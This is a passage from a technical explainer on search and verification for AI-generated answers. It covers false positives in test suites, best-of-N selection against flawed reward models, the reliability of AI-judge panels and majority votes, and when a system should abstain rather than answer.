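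Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong if a weaker model had written them. This can prevent a weak model from matching a stronger one by sampling more, even if sampling is free. If 80% of the weak model's passing programs are correct, for example, it can't match a stronger model that is right 90% of the time on its first try. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that couldn't match GPT-4o for this reason. These models are all old, but the same limit applies whenever a weak model's passing programs are correct less often than a stronger model's first tries.

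They then asked how many tries are worth making when a wrong answer does harm. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed the tests lost between 0 and 8 points, and finding no passing program scored 0. They deducted nothing for computation. When a wrong program lost 4 points, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they examined. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of tries was zero.

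This seems odd at first, since the tenth try at a task is just as likely to succeed as the first. The explanation is that most of the tasks still unsolved after nine tries are hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, and the generator gets them right 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it gets them right 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Bayes' rule then gives these figures for a task on which all earlier tries have failed:

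| Try | Chance that the task is easy | Chance that a passing program is correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 84% |
| Second | 17% | 58% |
| Third | 3% | 42% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third try isn't worth making, because a program that passes on that try is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does ten times as much harm, even the first try does more harm than good on average.

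Across a mixture of tasks, answers accepted after more tries are less likely to be correct, so the number of tries is evidence about an answer's reliability. On any one task, however, an accepted answer is equally reliable whether it comes early or late.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier passed a solution, then asked human experts to recheck a sample of the passing solutions. The experts rejected 28% of solutions to problems that took two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts, and 49% for five to eight. Results from two AI judges showed the same trend but with far fewer rejections, at most 24% in the hardest group. Rao and colleagues focus mainly on solutions that reach the expected answer through faulty reasoning, so some of the rejected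 solutions may still have had the right answer.

Reliability falls faster for some models than for others. Stroebl and colleagues saw a steep decline for Llama 3.1 70B and a much more gradual one for the Code Llama and Command families, and could not explain the difference. A limit on tries that suits one model may therefore be wrong for another.

### Why better generators fool fixed tests

Stroebl and colleagues report that false positives become rarer as models improve, while Iyengar reports that they become more common. Both can be right because Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, and Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, which is f in the formula.

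Suppose (with invented figures) that a weak model is right 10% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass. If every correct program passes, 31% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's share is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though a larger fraction of them pass.

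The value of f rises very regularly with the models' ability. On HumanEval, Iyengar found a rank correlation of 0.97 between a model's accuracy and the share of its wrong programs that passed. The correlation was 0.95 for ten models on MBPP, and three models on a set of programming-contest problems came out in the same order. A likely reason is that a weak model's mistakes often break a program completely, while a strong model's mistakes affect only unusual inputs that a short test suite doesn't try.

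For verifiers that give scores, the rise was largely a matter of calibration. Iyengar compared wrong answers from a large and a small Llama 3.1 model using 19 reward models, which are networks trained to score answers. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the large model's wrong answers more often than the small model's. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these thresholds, only nine of the 19 passed the large model's wrong answers more often, about what chance would give. The large model's answers had been scoring higher whether they were right or wrong.

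So a team that upgrades its generator can fix this problem in a scored verifier by measuring again and moving the threshold. With a pass/fail test suite, which has no threshold, the team needs new tests.

### Picking the highest score

The ceiling a/s doesn't apply to a system that returns the candidate with the highest score. As N grows, the selected candidate comes from higher in the score range, so Iyengar proves that the success rate approaches the fraction of candidates with the very highest scores that are correct. This fraction can be higher or lower than a/s.

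An invented scorer shows how a longer search can make results worse:

| Score | Share of candidates | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 1% | 20% |
| High | 20% | 80% |
| Low | 79% | 10% |

The scorer is good overall, but a rare kind of wrong answer gets very high scores. With one candidate, the system is right 24% of the time. With 20, the selected answer usually comes from the "high" group, and the system is right 68% of the time. With 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one candidate scores "very high", and the success rate falls to 42%. With 500, it falls to 20%, lower than with a single candidate, even though the winning score has kept rising.

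Even a scorer without such a flaw overrates its winners. If each score is the candidate's true quality plus some random error, the candidate with the highest score tends to be both good and overrated by chance. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Reddy M and Karmakar calculate the size of the effect when scores and true quality follow bell curves with correlation ρ. The winner's expected true quality is ρ times its expected score, with both measured in standard deviations above average. If ρ = 0.5, the best-scoring of ten candidates has an expected score of 1.5 and an expected quality of about 0.8, while the best-scoring of a hundred has an expected score of 2.5 and an expected quality of about 1.25. In this model, adding candidates raises the winner's expected quality but also widens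 the gap between its score and its quality.

Outside that model, the correlation was a poor predictor of how well a scorer selects answers. Reddy M and Karmakar report that one AI judge had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the true results of programs, yet with 32 candidates its picks scored 74% as well as picks made by running the tests. In their large artificial task, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% with 4,096 candidates. Correlation measures how well a scorer does across all candidates, but selection depends on the few at the top.

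How quickly the selected answers get worse also depends on the judge. On MBPP, the weaker of two AI judges did 84% as well as running the tests when it chose between two programs, but 73% as well when it chose among 32. The stronger judge went from 86% to 82%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Researchers call the decline in the invented example "inference-time reward hacking." Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, generated up to 512 answers to each grade-school mathematics question and picked the answer a reward model scored highest. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

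If true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, as in the invented example, then the quality of the selected answer can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as the search grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes these four shapes and states a theorem that no others are possible for any bounded measure of quality. That theorem is too broad, because the curve can have several peaks if quality goes up and down repeatedly along the score range.

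In that case, a developer can look for a single best number of candidates. Khalaf and colleagues' procedure, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers that have both a reward-model score and a true score to find the point at which further selection stops improving the true score. It can also tune two gentler selection rules. One picks an answer at random but favours high scores, with an adjustable strength. The other picks the highest-scoring answer from a random number of candidates.

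In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made a score misleading for only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With about 50 or more candidates, the tuned version of the first rule achieved a true score about 10% higher than choosing the top-scoring candidate did. If the score is misleading everywhere, the best setting ignores it and returns a random candidate.

Yu, Wu and Block's remedy is to lower the scores of unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. If the prediction for a new answer is far off, that answer is probably unlike those on which the reward model is reliable. With 512 candidate answers per grade-school problem, the method raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%, although accuracy peaked at 82.6% with fewer candidates. On BigBench-Hard, it raised accuracy at the largest number of candidates only to 11.0%, whereas ignoring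 the reward model and choosing the most typical answer gave 22.1%. The method seems better suited to routine problems than to a search for something new, where the correct answer may look unusual.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) take a related approach but limit how far the selected answers as a whole may differ from the generator's usual output. Yu, Wu and Block argue that this is too cautious because it makes unusual answers less likely to be selected even when the reward model scores them accurately.

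Another option is to check the top-ranked answers and retrain the verifier on the results. In their small program-finding task, Reddy M and Karmakar ran the 32 programs that a learned verifier ranked highest in each round and added the results to its training data. After ten rounds, the true score of its picks had risen from 0.15 to 0.31, while the score of an unchanged verifier's picks had fallen to 0.13. Labels on the verifier's own picks were about ten times as useful as labels on random programs. That advantage disappeared in a test on real code with a very weak verifier, whose picks were too poor to learn much from.

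HedgeTune and retraining both need some true scores, so they can make limited access to a trustworthy check go further but can't replace the check. Recalibrating the scores doesn't help a system that always returns the top-scoring candidate if the candidates stay in the same order, because the same one is still selected.

### How many tests a longer search needs

A test suite can remain effective in a longer search if it grows, and it doesn't have to grow very fast. Suppose each test is a random input, drawn independently of the candidates and the other tests, and we want to catch every program that fails on at least a fraction ε of inputs.

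1. One such program passes m tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm).
2. Among N candidates, the probability that at least one such program passes is at most N times as large, or N·e^(−εm).
3. To keep this below a chosen risk δ, we need m = ln(N/δ)/ε tests.

The number of tests needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If every candidate program fails on 5% of inputs, keeping the risk that any of them passes every test to 1% takes 93 tests for one candidate, 231 for a thousand and 369 for a million. Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds about 46 tests. If a thousand such programs were given only 93 tests, about eight would pass them all.

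Rare faults take many more tests to rule out, because the number needed is inversely proportional to ε. Ruling out a fault that affects one input in 10,000 takes about 115,000 tests when there are a thousand candidates. If the tests never include the kind of input that triggers a fault, no number of tests will expose it. For the Django bug, a million tests with text passwords would not have exposed a patch that fails on numeric ones.

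The calculation also fails if the search uses the test results to revise its candidates. Later candidates then depend on the tests, so passing those tests is weaker evidence that a candidate is correct. A simple precaution is to keep some tests hidden, use them once on the finished candidates, and draw new ones if the search resumes.

### Where more search does help

The formula assumes that the candidates for a task are independent draws with the same p, t and f throughout. Iyengar warns that duplicated and near-duplicated answers can make it inaccurate, especially in long searches. The formula also doesn't describe searches that learn from earlier attempts, such as evolutionary methods and agents that revise their work. Such a search may raise p, which lifts the ceiling, but it may also raise f if it learns to satisfy the verifier without solving the task.

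Within those assumptions, more search is most valuable when false accepts are very rare. If f is zero, the probability of success is 1 − (1 − tp)^N, which approaches 100% as N grows for any task the generator can solve. If a prover succeeds once in a thousand tries and the checker accepts 90% of its correct proofs, there is about a 99% chance of an accepted proof after 5,000 tries. The extra attempts that took GPT-6 Astra from two solved Erdős conjectures to five were a good use of search because a failed attempt cost money but could not produce a false theorem.

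Small searches can also do well with an imperfect verifier. Iyengar shows that false accepts lower the success rate by at most N × f, the number of candidates times the false-accept rate. If the tests pass one wrong program in 10,000, this lowers the success rate of a 100-candidate search by at most one percentage point. The public tests for programming-contest problems rarely accept wrong programs, and success on those problems kept rising over the whole range of budgets that Iyengar tried, from 2.9% with a budget worth four samples from a small model to 15.3% with a budget worth 256.

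Adding a different model to the search can help with tasks that the first never solves, but only if the two models fail on different tasks. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B mostly failed on the same MATH problems. In Iyengar's analysis, mixing them would have added 5 percentage points if their failures had been independent, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

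## Can agreement among samples or AI judges replace a verifier?

Agreement can replace a verifier only if the samples or judges make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. Samples from one model tend to repeat the same misunderstanding, and a persuasive wrong answer can convince a whole panel of judges. Agreement still helps to choose between short answers and to screen out weak ones, but its value varies so much that a team has to measure it.

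Agreement is attractive because counting votes requires no tests, proof or answer key. In majority voting, also called self-consistency, a model answers the same question several times and the system returns the most common final answer. In self-checking, a model assesses its own answer. In a panel, several AI judges, or one judge asked several times, vote on each candidate answer, and the system may require a majority or unanimity.

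Vote counts give some evidence of whether an answer is right. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had small models answer each question four times. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, an answer with three of the four votes was right 78% of the time, one with two votes 51%, and one with a single vote 10%. But on JEEBench's mathematics questions, which are much harder and come from an engineering entrance exam, 46% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

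Majority voting also requires answers short enough to match and count. Two correct proofs may have almost no sentences in common, so *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) leaves majority voting out of its comparison of methods for research mathematics.

### What independent votes would be worth

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 80/20, or 4, so a 10% chance of being correct becomes 31%. If five such judges with independent errors all accept the answer, the odds rise by a factor of 4⁵ = 1,024 and the chance becomes 99%. If the five always give the same verdict, the chance is still 31%.

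The Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, rests on the same assumption. If each voter is right more often than not and voters err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

Judges are independent if, when one accepts a wrong answer, another is no more likely to accept it too. Asking one judge repeatedly averages out the random part of its verdicts but doesn't provide this independence. If the judge accepts a particular wrong proof nine times in ten, more calls only make acceptance more certain.

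Different models share errors too. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between two accurate models. Other work summarised in the paper found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so a panel of better judges may also be less independent.

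### When extra votes lower the ceiling

Iyengar gives an exact condition under which extra votes do harm. Each candidate has its own probability of being accepted on a single call to the judge. A majority vote over many calls almost always accepts a candidate if that probability is above one half and almost always rejects it if the probability is below one half.

1. Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of correct and wrong candidates that one call accepts, and T_k and F_k the shares that a majority of k calls accepts.
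2. The precision ceiling, written as odds, is p/(1 − p) × T_k/F_k, where p is the share of candidates that are correct.
3. Voting doesn't change p, so k votes lower the ceiling exactly when F_k/F₁ is greater than T_k/T₁.

Voting lowers the ceiling when it multiplies false accepts by a larger factor than true accepts. In one of Iyengar's examples, 40% of candidates are correct, and the judge always accepts 90% of these and always rejects the other 10%. For 60% of the wrong candidates, the judge has a 75% chance of accepting the candidate on each call. For the rest, the chance is 5%. A single call therefore accepts 47% of the wrong candidates, which gives a ceiling of 56%. A majority vote over a great many calls accepts 60% of them, which lowers the ceiling to 50%.

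Voting can raise the ceiling even when it increases false accepts. If each correct candidate instead has a 60% chance of acceptance on any one call, voting raises true accepts from 60% to almost 100%. The ceiling then rises from 46% to 53%, although false accepts grow as much as before.

Both outcomes occur with real judges. Iyengar used eight AI judges' verdicts on answers by Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, to compare one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority vote of nine such calls.

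| Nine calls compared with one | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | GPQA (hard science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 1.05 times as many | 0.75 times as many |
| Correct answers accepted | 1.03 times as many | 1.07 times as many |
| Average ceiling per task | about 72% either way | from 57% to 64% |
| Correct selections | between −0.3 and +0.1 points | between +1.2 and +4.8 points |

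On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges, and for these answers a larger vote only confirmed the mistake. Nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the tasks. On GPQA, the judges accepted wrong answers less consistently, and nine calls raised the ceiling on 86% of the tasks. The gain was largest, at 4.8 points, with 64 candidates to choose from.

Even on GPQA, more votes were not always the best use of money. When a judge call cost as much as a new candidate, the system scored 3.8 points below the best split of its budget if it always made nine calls, and 2.6 points below if it always made one. The gain from voting was also hard to predict from the judges' average error rates. With 64 candidates, a forecast based on those averages wrongly predicted a 10-point gain because it did not account for how the error rates changed with the difficulty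 of the question.

### A stronger checker can beat the vote

A majority vote counts only the final answers, but a checker can also read the reasoning behind them. Agrawal and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same samples. When a small model's four answers to a question did not all match, a checker read one solution for each distinct answer, without the vote counts, and could either pick an answer or keep the majority's choice. The checker was either the small model itself or gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model from OpenAI.

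| How the system chose | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Small model checks its own answers with a form | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| Larger model checks with the same form | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| Larger model checks in its own words | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Best possible choice among the four answers | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

Self-checking did worse than voting on all three sets, though the drop on JEEBench could be due to chance. A stronger checker with the same instructions did better than voting.

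Overturning a vote takes strong evidence. On GSM8K, an answer with three votes had odds of about 3.5 to 1 of being right, and an answer with one vote had odds of about 1 to 9. To justify choosing the single-vote answer, a checker must be at least 32 times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one. The small models were only 1.6 times as likely to approve their own answers when those were correct. For gpt-oss-120b, the ratio was 47.5.

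The self-checks often picked out the right sentence but misread it. In one problem, a girl earned $4 for each time she mowed the lawn after the first four times. The small model quoted that condition word for word, then approved a solution that counted $4 for every mowing.

The form, which asked the checker to quote each given fact and mark whether the solution matched it, hurt the checker's performance. Using the form, the larger model approved 87% of the correct answers on GSM8K but only 25% on JEEBench. Agrawal and colleagues recommend letting a stronger model judge in its own words.

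Half of the test problems were altered versions that gpt-oss-120b had already solved during their construction, which could have inflated its score as a checker. On the unaltered half, its free-form judgments still beat voting by 4.5, 9.8 and 13.2 points. A more serious gap is that nobody had gpt-oss-120b answer the original questions itself. If its own answers are better than the ones it picks, there is little reason to have it choose among a weaker model's answers. The checker also never saw the unanimous answers, including the 46% on JEEBench that were wrong.

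A larger model isn't necessarily a stronger judge. Pavlíček and colleagues gave open models 300 factual claims, each with a fixed set of evidence. A 9-billion-parameter model judged 186 correctly, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family got 156 right, mainly because it more often called the evidence insufficient. When they asked the smaller model five times, reordering the evidence each time, the majority answer was correct on 196 claims, a gain of 3.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 6.7).

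They also tested a procedure in which some models propose findings with quotations and another model audits them. Using a larger auditor, or one from another family, didn't make the verdicts correct more often or more independent of a single judge. Choosing auditors from different companies didn't produce different errors here, though it is still a sensible precaution.

A model's own test score also doesn't show how well it reviews. In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) describe two models that each answered 803 of the same 1,000 questions correctly on their own. Each then reviewed answers that a third model had drafted, 786 of which were correct. Haiku-4-5 corrected 98 errors but changed 122 correct answers into wrong ones, leaving 762 correct, 24 fewer than before the review. GPT-5.4-mini corrected 93 errors and introduced 66, leaving 813 correct, 27 more than before.

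### Sixteen votes out of sixteen at the Olympiad

NVIDIA's entry in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad relied on agreement alone. The Olympiad is a contest in which school students attempt six problems, each worth 7 points. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system wrote its proofs in ordinary prose and used no proof checker or other outside tool.

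1. Three versions of one model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, wrote 384 proofs between them. Eight different prompts suggested different strategies, such as proving small lemmas first or looking for counterexamples.
2. Two of the versions, both given extra training on proofs, judged every proof eight times each. A complete and correct proof scored 1, one with minor gaps 0.5, and one with a serious error 0.
3. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments were 1. An acceptance ended the search for that problem at the close of the round.
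4. If no proof passed, the system took up to 16 of the highest-ranked ones, added the judges' criticisms and wrote 192 revised proofs. It could run eight rounds in all.
5. A separate panel made 48 judgments of each finalist and picked the one to submit. If the system had accepted nothing, the highest-ranked proof became the only finalist.

Such a strict rule makes sense in this design because a false accept ends the search with a wrong proof, while a false reject usually only delays it. The rejected proof keeps its high score, and the next round can revise it.

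Moshkov and colleagues tested the rule on 300 proofs for a set of practice problems. They counted a proof as correct if a jury of three AI models from other companies gave it full marks. By that standard, 123 were correct and 177 were wrong.

| Favourable judgments required | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | False-accept rate | False-reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 23 | 2 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
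| 14 of 16 | 50 | 30 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 | 85 | 45 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

A rule that allowed two dissenting judgments would have accepted 27 more correct proofs and 28 more wrong ones. The team deliberately included many difficult, high-scoring proofs, so these rates are useful for comparing the rules but don't describe everything the system wrote.

Unanimity worked well here because the two judging versions made partly different mistakes. One approved eight wrong proofs all eight times it judged them, and the other rejected six of those proofs. Adding eight judgments from the more lenient third version removed only two more proofs, both correct.

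Of the two wrong proofs that survived, one lost a single mark over a formality. The other scored 0. It relied on a symmetry that doesn't hold, and an explicit counterexample refutes its answer. Each of the three versions had approved it eight times, so even a rule requiring all 24 judgments to be favourable would have accepted it.

The jury's members are also AI models, so the 1.1% is too low if they miss the same errors as the panel. Human experts provided some reassurance when they graded 14 proofs that an earlier version of the pipeline had accepted and found 13 fully correct. The other proof was for a problem whose statement lacked some assumptions.

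In the contest itself, however, two sets of AI judges agreed on a score that was too high. When time ran out, the system's own scores implied about 32 points out of 42, and the outside jury's later grading also came to about 32, but the official graders gave it 30. The difference came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, where both sets of AI judges gave too much credit to proofs that officially earned only one point each. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the judges probably shared a blind spot.

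On those two problems the search ran until the time limit, so no proof had passed all 16 judgments. The system submitted its highest-ranked proofs anyway. This makes sense in an Olympiad, because a wrong proof scores no less than a blank page and partial progress can earn marks. Without those two points, the system would have scored 28, one short of the gold cutoff. On the 30 practice problems, submitting unaccepted proofs raised the jury's total from 167 to 188.

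A mathematician who wants to build on a result, however, can lose days to a wrong proof. For that reader, the most useful part of the output would be the distinction between the four accepted proofs, which all earned full marks, and the two unaccepted ones. The contest gave no credit for that distinction.

### Judging answers that nobody knows

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied what AI judges can do without the official solutions that Olympiad graders have. It used 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The judges were meant to discard wrong answers before people checked the rest.

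Their main validator puts an answer through three tests. A model first infers what question the answer seems to address and compares that question with the real one. It then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. The validator runs each test three times and rejects the answer if any verdict is unfavourable.

Nie and colleagues still needed known answers to measure such validators, so they used 500 questions from an expert-written exam. The candidate answers came from 2025 models, and only about 65 were correct.

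| Validator | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, majority of five votes | 37 | 106 | 26% |
| OpenAI's o3, all five votes | 9 | 25 | 26% |
| Five different models, majority | 59 | 269 | 18% |
| Five different models, all five | 21 | 63 | 25% |
| Three-test validator, two models, both must accept | 16 | 24 | 40% |

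Requiring all five of o3's votes removed about three-quarters of both the correct and the wrong answers, so the accepted answers were no more reliable than before. By contrast, raising the required votes from 14 to 16 in the Nemotron audit removed 28 of the 30 wrong proofs but only 27 of the 50 correct ones. The best validator accepted under 6% of the wrong answers, but it also rejected three-quarters of the correct ones. Because there were nearly seven wrong answers for each correct one, it accepted more wrong answers than correct ones.

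On the 500 unanswered questions, 144 results passed validation. People were able to check 91 of them and found 10 correct. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist. The validator missed this error, but a library search would have caught it.

Son and colleagues' method, consequence-based utility, tests a candidate solution instead of asking a judge's opinion of it. A model is shown the hard question with the candidate solution as a worked example, then asked to solve a closely related question whose answer is known. The candidate's score is the share of 64 attempts that answer the related question correctly. A solution that uses a sound method should help the model with the related question, while one that uses a faulty method should help little or mislead it.

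One question asks for a count attached to a symmetry group. The correct answer is 11,504, but one candidate got 170 because it confused two kinds of object. A related question asks for the same count for a different group, so a solver that copies this mistake will get that question wrong too.

Son and colleagues tried this on research-level problems written by mathematics faculty. Each problem had nine AI-written solutions, four correct and five wrong, so a random pick would be right 44% of the time. When gpt-oss-120b acted as an ordinary judge, its top-ranked solution was correct 67% of the time. When the same model worked on the related questions instead, the top-ranked solution was correct 76% of the time, with a similar amount of computation. Many of the wrong solutions that the judge rated highly but that scored badly on related questions seemed polished but skipped essential steps.

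The method needs related questions with trustworthy answers, and these are expensive. The experts received about $600 for each problem with its variants and solutions. The questions must also be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. On a set of contest problems with close variants, a smaller model picked a correct solution 94% of the time using its ordinary judgments and 86% of the time using the new method. The new method probably did worse because the model could solve the variants whatever example it saw. Like any ranker, the method also puts one candidate first even if all nine are wrong.

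### When agreement is useful evidence

Agreement is useful evidence when tests on labelled answers show that the voting rule is much more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. As with any verifier, the reliability of an accepted answer also depends on how often the generator is correct. In the Nemotron audit, a correct proof was about 17 times as likely as a wrong one to win all 16 judgments. A proof that wins all 16 is therefore about 94% likely to be correct if half of the candidates are correct, but only 65% likely if one in ten is.

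Establishing a low false-accept rate takes many examples. If a panel rejects 300 out of 300 wrong answers, its true false-accept rate could still be about 1%. The answers should also come from many problems, because wrong answers to the same problem often share a flaw. Moshkov and colleagues' estimate of 1.1% has a 95% interval from 0 to 2.7%.

The team also needs to measure how far the judges' errors overlap, and raw agreement exaggerates it, since two accurate judges agree often simply because both are right. Pavlíček and colleagues use a corrected measure:

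κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of cases where both judges are right or both are wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if judges of the same accuracy were independent. Two independent judges that are each right 80% of the time would match in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. If they actually match in 84%, κ is 0.5, halfway between independent errors and identical ones.

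The labelled sample must include answers on which the judges agree. Checking only the disagreements takes less work and can show which of two procedures is better, but it misses the errors they share. Bui and Mai give an example with 48 AI-written reports on the accuracy of electricity forecasts in Singapore. Two ways of producing the reported figure differed on only five reports, and rechecking those five proved that the two were equally accurate. Recomputing all 48 figures from the source data then showed that each method was right on only eight, so at least 35 of the 43 figures on which they agreed were wrong.

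## When should the search stop and return nothing?

The search should stop and return nothing once the next answer its verifier accepts would be too likely to be wrong. The minimum acceptable probability of correctness depends on the value of a correct answer, the harm from a wrong one and the value of handing the task to somebody else. On some tasks, no amount of searching can produce an answer that meets this minimum, so the system should hand the task over without searching.

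### The bar for giving an answer

The rule comes from research on pattern recognition, where a machine that can't read a character may do better to reject it than to guess. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rejection rule and the tradeoff between errors and rejections. The same reasoning applies to search answers. Let b be the benefit of a correct answer, c the loss from a wrong one and h the value of handing the task over, all in the same units. Let P be the probability that the selected answer is correct.

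1. Answering is worth Pb − (1 − P)c on average.
2. Handing over is worth h.
3. Answering is at least as good when Pb − (1 − P)c ≥ h, which rearranges to P ≥ (c + h)/(b + c).

| Situation, with b = 1 | c | h | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer costs as much as a correct one is worth | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| A wrong answer costs nine times as much | 9 | 0 | 90% |
| The same, and a reviewer often solves the task | 9 | 0.5 | 95% |
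| The same, but handing over causes a harmful delay | 9 | −1 | 80% |
| A wrong answer costs 99 times as much | 99 | 0 | 99% |

A reviewer who is slow or often wrong lowers h, which lowers the threshold, so the threshold isn't a property of the model. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls it "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" and concludes that a system whose threshold can't change with the stakes is badly built.

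One way to adjust the bar is to write it into the task. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, under a scoring rule that deducts t/(1 − t) points for a mistake and gives one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know". At t = 90% the deduction is nine points, as in the second row of the table. The instruction helps only if the model adjusts its behaviour to t. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to do this, after an earlier training method failed to produce different behaviour at different targets.

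The option to abstain helps little when the penalty for a wrong answer is small. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) studies systems that learn a yes-or-no rule from examples. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ, and abstaining scores 0. Loss is the shortfall from full marks. Abstaining can reduce the worst-case loss by a factor of at most (1 + λ)/2, and not at all if λ is 1 or less. For example, if λ = 9, guessing a coin toss falls 10 points short half the time, an average loss of 5, while abstaining always loses 1. If λ = 1, guessing and abstaining both lose 1 on average.

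### When no amount of searching reaches the bar

If the precision ceiling is below the bar, more search can't justify an answer. The earlier search in which one candidate in ten was correct had a ceiling of 67%, so it should never answer when the bar is 90%. Raising the ceiling to 90% would require the verifier to be 81 times as likely to accept a correct candidate as a wrong one, which means accepting about 1.1% of wrong candidates instead of 5%. That gives the team a target, and running more agents before reaching it wastes money.

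*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) gives the example of a generator that is right 20% of the time and a verifier that accepts 90% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones. An accepted answer is right 82% of the time. If a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a correct one does good, the bar for returning an answer is 83%. Each try brings an expected benefit of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and an expected harm of 0.8 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.20. More tries therefore produce more correct answers but leave the user worse off, even if computation is free.

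In that example every try is like the last, so the calculation gives the same result each time. Either every try is worth making or none is, even if we charge for computation. Stopping partway makes sense only if something changes as the search goes on, and the main thing that changes is what we have learned about the task from the failures.

### Why a late acceptance is probably wrong

Stroebl and colleagues used a mixture of easy and hard tasks to show why answers accepted late are less reliable: the tasks still unsolved by then are mostly hard. A similar example gives a stopping rule. Suppose the generator can solve half of the tasks it receives. Each candidate is correct with probability 0.3 on a solvable task and is never correct on the others. The verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 2% of wrong ones. Nobody knows in advance whether a task is solvable, and the search stops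 at the first acceptance. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the accepted answer is correct.

1. On a solvable task, a try produces an accepted correct answer with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and an accepted wrong one with probability 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014. The verifier rejects the candidate with the remaining probability, 0.716.
2. On an unsolvable task, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability 0.02 and rejects it with probability 0.98.
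3. Each rejection therefore multiplies the odds that the task is solvable by 0.716/0.98, or about 0.73. The odds start at 1, so before try k they are r = 0.73^(k − 1).
4. A first acceptance at try k is correct with probability 0.27r/(0.284r + 0.02).

| First acceptance at try | Chance, before that try, that the task is solvable | Chance that the accepted answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 89% |
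| 4 | 28% | 81% |
| 5 | 22% | 76% |
| 9 | 8% | 51% |
| 10 | 6% | 43% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 3% |

The search should keep trying only while the figure in the last column is at or above the bar. With a bar of 50%, it should stop after nine tries, and with a bar of 80%, after four. With a bar of 90%, it shouldn't start, because even a first-try acceptance is right only 89% of the time. For a bar θ, the condition for making try k is r ≥ 0.02θ/(0.27 − 0.284θ), provided θ is below the 95% ceiling for solvable tasks.

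The search should stop sooner if we count the computation it uses. With a bar of 80% (c = 4), the third try adds about 2.2% of a correct answer's value on average, and the fourth adds only 0.25%. If the computation for each try is worth 1% of a correct answer's value, the limit should be three tries.

The effect on a whole workload is easier to see from the limits themselves:

| Limit on tries | Correct answers | Wrong answers | No answer | Share of answers that are wrong |
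|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 2% | 85% | 11% |
| 4 | 35% | 6% | 59% | 14% |
| 9 | 45% | 11% | 44% | 19% |
| 20 | 47% | 19% | 33% | 29% |
| 100 | 48% | 46% | 7% | 49% |

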